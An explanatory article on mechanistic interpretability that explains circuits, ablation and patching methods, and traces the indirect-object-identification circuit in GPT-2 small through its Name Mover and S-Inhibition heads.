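# Circuits as subgraphs of a neural network: knockouts and the indirect-object-identification circuit in GPT-2 small

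## What a circuit is, and the task used to study one

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable piece of the network's behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by examining its internals. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the usual procedure as a loop in which researchers split the network into components, propose a function for each one, and test the proposal against what the network does. If the test fails, they revise the proposal and test again.

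The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one word to another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this circuit the most studied in any language model. GPT-2 small is small by current standards, but researchers still test their methods on it. It was one of four models in a 2025 circuit-finding competition (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

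### How GPT-2 small turns text into a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. For each token the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

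The stream then passes through 12 layers. In each layer, 12 attention heads work in parallel and each add a vector to the stream, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds one more. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the model's probabilities for the next token. To predict what follows "gave a drink to", the model uses the stream at the position of "to".

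Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. In GPT-2 small, its final value at any position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so researchers can ask how much each term contributed.

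Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a query vector from the stream there, and a key vector from the stream at every position j up to and including i. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each j, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector at each j, mixes the values according to the attention weights, and maps the mixture back into the stream through an output matrix. If xⱼ stands for the stream at position j (after the rescaling described below), and W_OV for the value and output matrices multiplied together, then

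output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues point out that this calculation splits into two separate parts. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes when it attends there. They call these parts the head's "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", a narrower use of "circuit" than in the rest of this subject. Each head also works through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, so it reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream, and two heads can easily avoid interfering with each other. Heads are usually labeled layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

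An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and researchers have found them much harder to interpret than heads.

The model applies layer norm to the input to each attention layer and MLP, and to the final stream before the unembedding. Layer norm subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the vector to a standard size, and applies a learned linear map. Because the rescaling depends on everything in the stream, a head's share of a logit is only approximate, even though its share of the final stream is exact.

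### The model as a graph

These components and the flow of information between them form a computational graph. Miller and colleagues describe three ways to draw it, which all represent the same calculation but differ in which pieces a researcher can isolate.

The residual drawing is closest to how the code runs. The residual stream runs from input to output, and every head and MLP reads from it and adds its output back to it. In this drawing, changing a component's output changes the stream, which changes the input of every later component.

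The factorised drawing removes the backbone. The input to head 9.6 is the embedding plus the outputs of all components in earlier layers, so the graph can have a separate edge from each component to every later one. A researcher can then change what 9.6 receives from head 7.3 while every other head still receives the original output of 7.3.

In the "treeified" drawing, a component that feeds several later ones appears once for each path through it. Each path from input to output is therefore separate, and a researcher can alter one without altering the others, even if they share a component.

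The finer drawings have many more pieces. For GPT-2 small, ignoring token positions, the counts work out as follows:

| Drawing | Smallest piece a researcher can alter | Number of pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual | A component's whole output | 156 |
| Factorised | One component's output as one later component reads it | 11,611 |
| Treeified | One complete path from input to output | about 10¹⁷ |

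The last figure comes from multiplying the options in each layer. A path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it, so there are 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths. Miller and colleagues leave out path-level experiments because there are so many paths. They also split each head's input into its query, key and value parts, since an earlier head can affect any of the three separately, which brings the number of edges to 32,491.

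Wang and colleagues represent the model as a computational graph M, whose nodes are the terms of its forward pass (one run from input tokens to logits) and whose edges are the interactions between those terms. They define a circuit C as a subgraph of M "responsible for some behavior". Any selection of nodes and edges is a subgraph, and the whole of M is trivially responsible for everything the model does, so the definition is only meaningful with a way to run C by itself and compare the result with the full model. Wang and colleagues run C by itself by knocking out every node outside it. Miller and colleagues are careful to write that a circuit "is alleged to" implement a behaviour.

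Wang and colleagues also define each node as a pair of a head and a token position, because a head may matter at one word of the sentence and do nothing useful at another. This makes the circuit sound much smaller, since its 26 heads are 18% of the heads in the model but it contains only 1.1% of the (head, token position) pairs.

### From features to heads

Before researchers applied the idea of a circuit to language models, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used it in *Zoom In* to study image classifiers, mainly a network called InceptionV1. The nodes were originally features, and the edges were the weights between features in adjacent layers. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations, and is often a single neuron. In one circuit, a car detector draws on features from earlier layers and responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the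 top.

Much of the evidence in this early work came from reading weights. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and they take input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection between two such neurons is a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, while detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along it. To check their account of how a curve-detecting circuit worked, they used it to set all the circuit's weights by hand, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons.

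The method is harder to apply when a neuron has several unrelated meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. They suggested that this happens because networks save space by spreading one feature over many neurons that mainly detect other features, which they called superposition.

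Elhage and colleagues extended the circuits programme to transformers in 2021 and had to change the units of analysis. MLP neurons in language models were hard to interpret. The individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Attention heads looked more promising, so they trained toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and described how heads in different layers combine. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends, and changes to the values affect what it moves.

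Elhage and colleagues' main discovery was a two-head circuit of this kind. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so writes "the previous token was A" into the stream at B. At the later A, a second-layer head attends to B because B's key carries that information, and raises the logit of B as the next token. They named the second head an induction head, and confirmed that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

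Wang and colleagues then applied this approach to a complete, naturally trained model. They describe their definition as coarser than the one in *Zoom In*, because the nodes are components of the architecture and have no meaning by themselves. A feature node comes with an interpretation ("wheel", "curve at this angle"), whereas a node such as "head 9.6 at the last token" is only a location. Researchers have to find out separately what the head does there, and it may do different things on different text. However, the search is much smaller, with only 144 heads to consider, and the boundaries between nodes are clear.

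The choice of node also determines what the finished circuit can explain. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used only attention heads as nodes because they reasoned that their task only requires moving information between tokens. They treated the MLPs as part of the paths between heads, so the circuit does not show what the MLPs contribute. Other researchers have used whole layers, neurons, or subspaces of the residual stream as nodes. In the 2025 competition, nodes were typically heads and MLPs, so the component-level definition remains in general use.

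Researchers have also returned to features, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. The added detail requires many more nodes. The sparse autoencoder that Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used on GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* has 24,576 features for a single point in the stream. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) directly compares feature-level circuits with the head-level circuit, on the Mary and John sentence and a variant with the first two names swapped. The feature-level circuits agreed closely with the head-level one, but they also showed that the model handles the two name orders somewhat differently, a distinction that earlier work had not drawn. Two prompts are weak evidence for the size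 of that difference, but the comparison suggests that head-level nodes can hide real variation inside a circuit whose outline is correct.

### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues set out to explain a behaviour called indirect object identification, or IOI. They wanted a task that occurs in ordinary English and that a simple procedure could solve. For IOI, that procedure is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

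The name that should come next is the indirect object, or IO ("Mary" in the example). The other name is the subject, or S, and occurs twice. S1 is its first mention and S2 its second. END is the last token of the prompt, which is always "to", and is where the model makes its prediction.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each in two name orders. In the ABBA order, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject, one prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The BABA version starts "Then, John and Mary" and is otherwise identical. Including both orders matters because a model that always repeated the first name would be right on every ABBA prompt but wrong on every BABA prompt. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common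 words. Each of these words is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position, and it makes sense to average a head's output at, say, S2 across many of them.

The templates cover a narrow range of English. In thirteen of them, one person gives something to another, and in the other two, someone speaks after an argument. In a February 2023 note on follow-up research, Chris Olah, who had worked on *Zoom In* and the 2021 framework, wrote that Wang and colleagues had analysed their circuit only on a narrow sub-distribution. Later datasets are larger. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates and 166 first names to generate 10,000 examples per data split.

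The main measure of performance is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. Softmax exponentiates logits, so the difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. It is positive when the model prefers the right name. Anything that raises both names equally, such as evidence that some name should come next, cancels out. The measure also suits the additive structure of the stream. Each logit is the dot product of the final stream, after layer norm, with that token's unembedding vector, so

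logit difference = (u_IO − u_S) · LN(x)

where the u's are the unembedding vectors of the two names, x is the final stream at END, and LN is the layer norm. Apart from the rescaling, every head's direct contribution to the answer is one term in a sum.

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. The model gave IO a higher probability than S on 99.3% of prompts, and IO's mean probability was 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of IO, so on a typical prompt S gets only one or two percent of the probability. About half of the probability goes to words other than the two names.

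The 99.3% is therefore not the model's accuracy in the everyday sense. In a May 2026 audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a stricter test. They had GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts, always taking its most probable token, and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the IO name. The model succeeded on 79.7%, and across five randomly generated sets of prompts the figure ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. The two papers measured different things, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported.

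Most of the failures in the 300-prompt audit came from prompts whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects. A plausible reason is that English often continues "the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house". If so, the model could still rank the right name far above the wrong one on those prompts, and the logit difference would not show a failure.

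## Knockouts: how a subgraph is run on its own

To run a circuit on its own, a researcher needs a rule for its missing inputs. Head 9.6, for example, reads a sum that includes the outputs of 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLPs. If only a few of those heads belong to the circuit, the researcher still has to decide what the others contribute. Dropping their terms from the sum is also a decision, because it replaces their outputs with vectors of zeros, which the model may never produce on real text.

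Wang and colleagues use knockouts, also known as ablations. To knock out a node is to replace its output with a value that lacks the information the researcher wants to remove. They define C(x), the output of circuit C on input x, as the logits that the full model M produces when every node in M \ C (the nodes of M outside C) is knocked out. Miller and colleagues write this in the notation of causal inference, which comes to

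C(x) = M(x | do(a = ã) for every node a outside C)

where ã is the replacement value, and "do" marks a value that the researcher sets by hand.

To compute C(x), the researcher runs the model on x and overwrites the output of each node outside the circuit. Nodes inside the circuit compute as usual, but they read a residual stream that contains the replacements, so their outputs can differ from those in a normal run. If a head belongs to the IOI circuit only at END, the researcher knocks it out at every other position. Wang and colleagues never knock out MLPs, layer norms or embeddings, so their C(x) includes them.

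The same subgraph therefore has a different C(x) for each choice of ã. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by evaluating a circuit only together with a "patching setting", which specifies what to replace and where the new values come from.

### Zeros, noise, averages and borrowed values

To see the differences, suppose a node outputs a = 5 + s, where s is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The 5 never changes, so only s carries information about the input, and the aim is to remove it. The next node computes max(0, a − 4), which is 2 when s = +1 and 0 when s = −1.

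Zero ablation sets a to 0. The next node then outputs max(0, −4) = 0, the same as when s = −1, so the network behaves as if it had received that value of s, although the aim was to give it none. Zero ablation also deletes the 5, without which the next node doesn't work properly. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes real heads in the same way: a head's output is its average plus a deviation that depends on the input, and zero ablation removes both.

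Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suggested that later nodes rely on the average output of earlier ones as a built-in constant. This is a particular concern in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most involved in various grammatical phenomena. The accuracy losses from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999) in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero, but the correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2.

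Still, a small set of components can sometimes work under zero ablation. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and counted single MLP units and single channels of attention heads as components. Eight of them were enough to produce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero, while eight random components failed on all 115 predictions tested. A failure under zero ablation is harder to interpret, because the circuit might be missing a component or only a constant.

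To use Gaussian noise, the researcher usually adds large random numbers to the input embeddings of the important words, runs the model, and uses the activations from this noisy run. The noisy embeddings still contain the originals, so the deletion can be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than in one well-known study.

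Strong noise can also break parts of the model it was not aimed at. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) added noise to the embedding of S2 in 500 IOI prompts, with a scale three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The circuit's Name Mover Heads, which attend from END to a name and copy it to the output, put 0.58 of their attention on IO in clean prompts, but 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1 under noise. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced S2 with the IO name, which produces an ordinary IOI sentence with the roles reversed, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the other name.

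Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that steer the Name Movers. After the name swap, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise it reached only 0.49, so the noise had apparently disrupted more than the information about S2. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend swapping in similar words whenever possible.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead replaces a head's output directly with noise from a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation as the head's real outputs in each dimension. This keeps the numbers at a normal size and removes the original value completely, but it ignores any relationship between dimensions.

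Mean ablation replaces a node's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share. In the example, the average of a is 5, which keeps the 5 and removes s, so the next node outputs 1, halfway between its two normal outputs. However, the node never outputs 5 normally, because a is always either 4 or 6.

Resample ablation avoids this by copying the node's output from a run on another prompt. In the example, a becomes 4 or 6, and the next node outputs 0 or 2. Each replacement is a value the node really produces, but it carries information about the wrong input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of information about the real input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information.

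They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The loss is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they match. If the component's information is missing, a sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Resampling can therefore overstate the importance of a component's information.

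For the same reason, resampling is a demanding test of a claim that some nodes are irrelevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) mainly validates circuits with mean ablation. It also reports early results for a requirement that any supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on pretraining text without harming performance. This requirement was much harder to satisfy.

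### When the average is an abnormal value

Mean ablation worked well in the example because the next node's output for 5 fell between its two normal outputs. Suppose the next node computes |a − 5| instead. It now outputs 1 whether a is 4 or 6, so removing s should not affect its output. But mean ablation gives |5 − 5| = 0, an output that no real input produces.

The table gives the results for both versions of the second node. The error is the average squared difference from the node's normal output. The last row uses the constant that minimizes this error.

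| Replacement | Output of max(0, a − 4) | Error | Output of abs(a − 5) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (normal run) | 2 or 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 or 0, at random | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Resampling does worse than the mean with the first node and better with the second, so neither method is always less disruptive. Li and Janson show that if everything downstream is linear, the mean gives the lowest squared error of any constant. In transformers, which are far from linear, the mean can be arbitrarily bad.

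An abnormal value can also make a circuit look better than it is. If a third node in the example responded only to inputs below 0.5, mean ablation would activate it even though no real input does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later computation ignores it, but "pernicious" if it produces the expected behaviour through a hidden pathway that the model does not normally use. The two cases are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

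Resampling does not fully solve this problem either. Li and Janson note that a network's internal values nearly determine one another, so changing one of them almost always creates a combination that no input would produce, even if the new value is ordinary by itself. However, *Weight-sparse transformers* argues that abnormal activations should damage performance much more often than they improve it. If that is right, off-distribution replacements will more often make a good circuit look bad than the reverse.

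### Learned constants

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the least harmful constant, a method they call optimal ablation. The replacement for a node is

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L( M(x with the node set to a), M(x) ) ]

where E is the average over the task's prompts and L is the KL divergence between the altered model's output and the normal output. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The same constant then replaces the node's output on every prompt.

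This constant causes the smallest loss of any replacement chosen independently of the input. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss than the best constant. Resampling draws many values, and its expected loss is the average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest. Because a* contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements, Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing.

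Optimal ablation therefore does less damage by definition, but the size of the gap is informative. Li and Janson measured it on the IOI task by ablating each head and MLP separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. On their account, at least two thirds of the damage that a standard knockout does to a typical component comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

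The gap is also large when many parts are knocked out at once. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with 1,000 edges under several kinds of ablation. The best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower loss than the best under resampling.

Optimal ablation replaces a node's output with whichever constant helps the model most. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which name is right on a particular one. But it can be a value that the node never outputs, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many unused mechanisms would be wasteful. That argument is about what training tends to produce, so it does not establish what happened in a particular circuit.

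Another option is to train the model so that zero does mean "no information". Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, can have this effect. But this requires changing the model that the researcher wanted to study, and dropout tends to spread the same work over many components, which makes circuits harder to isolate.

### Which prompts supply the average

In mean ablation, the choice of reference prompts determines which information a knockout removes. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so if the mean were taken over IOI prompts, the average output of a head that detects repetition would still indicate that a name has appeared before. Knocking out that head would leave in place information the model needs to solve the task.

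Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". No name is repeated and no answer is uniquely right, but the next word should still be a name. Averaging over these prompts removes information about which names appear and whether one is repeated. The average is not completely neutral, though. For a head that detects repetition, it should look like the output for a sentence with no repeated name, but an IOI prompt does repeat a name.

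They also computed a separate average for each template and token position. The second token is a name in "When Mary and John went" but a comma in "Then, Mary and John went". Averaging over both templates would mix names with commas and remove grammatical information unrelated to choosing between Mary and John. According to Miller and colleagues, each average came from only about seven prompts, so it probably kept traces of the particular names in them.

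Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts at each position without separating the templates. Their IOI prompts vary in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the average would just be that prompt's own value. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Li and Janson call a knockout "total" if the replacement is independent of the input and "partial" if it is not. Wang and colleagues use a separate average for each template, so strictly speaking their knockout is partial. Resampling from a matched prompt, such as an ABC version of the same sentence, is also partial, and anything the two prompts share survives the replacement. *Weight-sparse transformers* points out that activation patching therefore misses activations that are critical to the task but differ only between pairs of prompts, not within a pair.

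The choice of ablation method can decide whether a connection belongs in a circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The connection from the input to its one active attention head matters only because it carries position information, which is the same for every text. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the circuit works without the connection. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit needs the connection. Both results are correct, because resampling tests only for information that varies between texts, while zero ablation also tests for information that stays the same.

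For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next. They suggest mean ablation for studying only how the model picks the right name. The choice also changes how well the published IOI circuit scores.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Activation patching can run in two directions. Both use a run of the model on a clean prompt and another on a corrupted version of that prompt, which has a different right answer or none. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary for it. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also damage a clean run.

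Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the two directions can disagree. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour occurs when a third component outputs 1.

| Third component | Noising A in the clean run | Denoising A in the corrupted run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, nothing returns |
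| A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1, the behaviour returns |

Noising one component at a time reveals both inputs to an AND gate but neither input to an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. Transformers contain both structures. One head may need another's output to work, which resembles AND. Two heads may perform the same function, or one may take over when the other fails (self-repair), which resembles OR.

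"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, since a sufficient component may still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact and so already includes their effects. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words.

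The same issue affects tests of whole circuits. One such test runs the model on a corrupted prompt and pastes in clean activations for every node in the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that clean information can then get in through connections outside the circuit, because the pasted activations come from a run of the full model. If the circuit lacked an important early head, the pasted activations of later heads would still include its effects. Computing C(x) avoids this problem because the model runs on the clean input with everything outside the circuit knocked out, so the circuit's nodes must recompute their outputs from what remains.

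Results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts, because patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda, who tested only denoising, first replaced S2 with the IO name. When they patched heads one at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed S1 and IO instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Because their single-head searches with S2 corrupted missed parts of the known circuit, they thought that finding all of it required manual inspection and path patching, which restricts a replacement to chosen routes between components.

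## Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small roughly follows the simple procedure for the IOI task, with one main class of attention heads for each step: finding the names, dropping the repeated one, and outputting the one that remains. They found the classes in reverse order, because a head's direct contribution to the logits is easier to isolate than its influence through later heads. They started with the heads that act directly on the logits, then traced back through the heads that influence those until they reached heads that detect simple patterns in the words of the prompt.

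### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head affects the output, but not by which route. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of head 7.9 with its output from an ABC prompt, and the logit difference falls. Head 7.9 may normally raise the logit of the correct name directly, change where head 9.9 attends, or change head 8.6, which in turn changes 9.9. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate these possibilities. It alters what one head (the sender) contributes to one chosen input of a later component (the receiver) and blocks every route through a third head.

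To test whether 7.9 affects the query of 9.9, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the matching ABC prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with 7.9 set to its ABC output. Freeze all other heads by setting them to their outputs from step 1, but let the MLPs and layer norms recompute.
4. During this run, save the query that 9.9 would compute from the altered stream.
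5. Run the IOI prompt one last time, replace only that query, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in logit difference in the last run measures how much the model relies on the route from 7.9 to the query of 9.9. Because head 8.6 stays frozen in step 3, it can't pass on any change in 7.9. The MLPs do recompute, so a route that this method counts as direct may still go through them. If the receiver is the logits, the researcher saves the final residual stream in step 4 instead of a query. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

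*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the method that does not freeze the other components. Its scores therefore include influence that travels through intermediate components, so a high score does not establish that one head directly affects another.

The backward search has since become a standard procedure. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows it, patching each head's route to the logits and then each head's route to the heads just found. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalized the patching method from single links to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, feeds a different prompt into all the others, and measures how much the output changes.

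As with other forms of patching, the choice of prompts limits what the method can detect. A head that raises the logits of names in general behaves much the same on IOI and ABC prompts, so the method would hardly detect it.

### Heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues first patched the route from each head at END to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output toward the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally push it away from that name, since patching either one sharply raised the logit difference.

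On IOI prompts, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name. This suggested that the heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. They tested the idea in two ways.

"Interpretability in the Wild" first compares how much each head attends to a name with how far its output points towards that name's unembedding vector, which approximates the head's effect on the name's logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. This calculation leaves out the final layer norm, but the paper reports similar results from more complicated versions that tried to include it.

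They then tested whether the weights of these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value-output matrix W_OV, as if the head attended only to that name. They converted the result into logits and counted a success if the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. The success rate, or copy score, was above 95% for all three Name Movers and below 20% for an average head. I think this is the stronger of the two tests because it separates what a head copies from where it attends.

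Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' outputs, the copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. It is odd for a trained model to contain heads that oppose the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this is a form of hedging, since a very confident model incurs a large loss when it is wrong.

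Both kinds of head also affect predictions outside the IOI task. When a sequence of random tokens occurs twice in a row, most of the Name Movers raise the logit of the correct next token, and the Negative Name Movers lower it.

### Heads that steer the Name Movers

A Name Mover copies whatever it attends to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on where it attends. Earlier heads could influence a Name Mover through its values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because they seem just to copy names. They also set aside the keys, because the IO name comes early in the sentence and heads can only read from the current position and earlier ones. When the model processes "Mary", no name has been repeated yet, so the key at "Mary" cannot mark it as the right answer. This argument does not cover the key at S2, where a name has already been repeated. The remaining option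 was the query at END.

Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries and found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 matter. When they patched all four together, the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. So in a normal run, these heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject, which is why they are called S-Inhibition Heads. At END, they attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51.

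If this account is right, an S-Inhibition head matters mainly because it changes what the Name Movers write. It could also change how much a given Name Mover output affects the logit difference. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested for this second effect. They fixed the output of a Name Mover, changed the output of an S-Inhibition head, and measured whether the fixed output still had the same effect on the logit difference. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. The effects of the two heads' outputs on the logit difference are therefore nearly additive. The experiment does not test the query route, because fixing a Name Mover's output also stops its query from having any influence.

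### The token signal and the position signal

S-Inhibition heads attend to S2 but make the Name Movers avoid S1. Wang and colleagues found that the heads do this with two signals. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, here "John", and the position signal carries where that name first occurred. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the position signal as an instruction not to attend to the first name, or not to attend to the second.

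In a normal prompt the two signals agree, so Wang and colleagues built prompts in which the signals conflict. They ran the model on an altered prompt, took the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. They used activation patching here to preserve the interactions between Name Movers, because later ones respond to earlier ones.

The table shows the results for each combination of signals, with example names for an original prompt of the form "Mary and John … John".

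| Prompt that supplies the S-Inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Fitted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
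| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Inverting the token signal halves the logit difference, but Mary's logit is still higher than John's. Inverting the position signal alone makes John's logit higher. With both inverted, John leads by almost as much as Mary normally does, and the Name Movers attend to S1 and copy it. This is strong evidence that the four heads control which name the model predicts, since the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt.

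The fitted values come from a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted signal. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. All six fitted values are too low, by about 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would remove much of the error.

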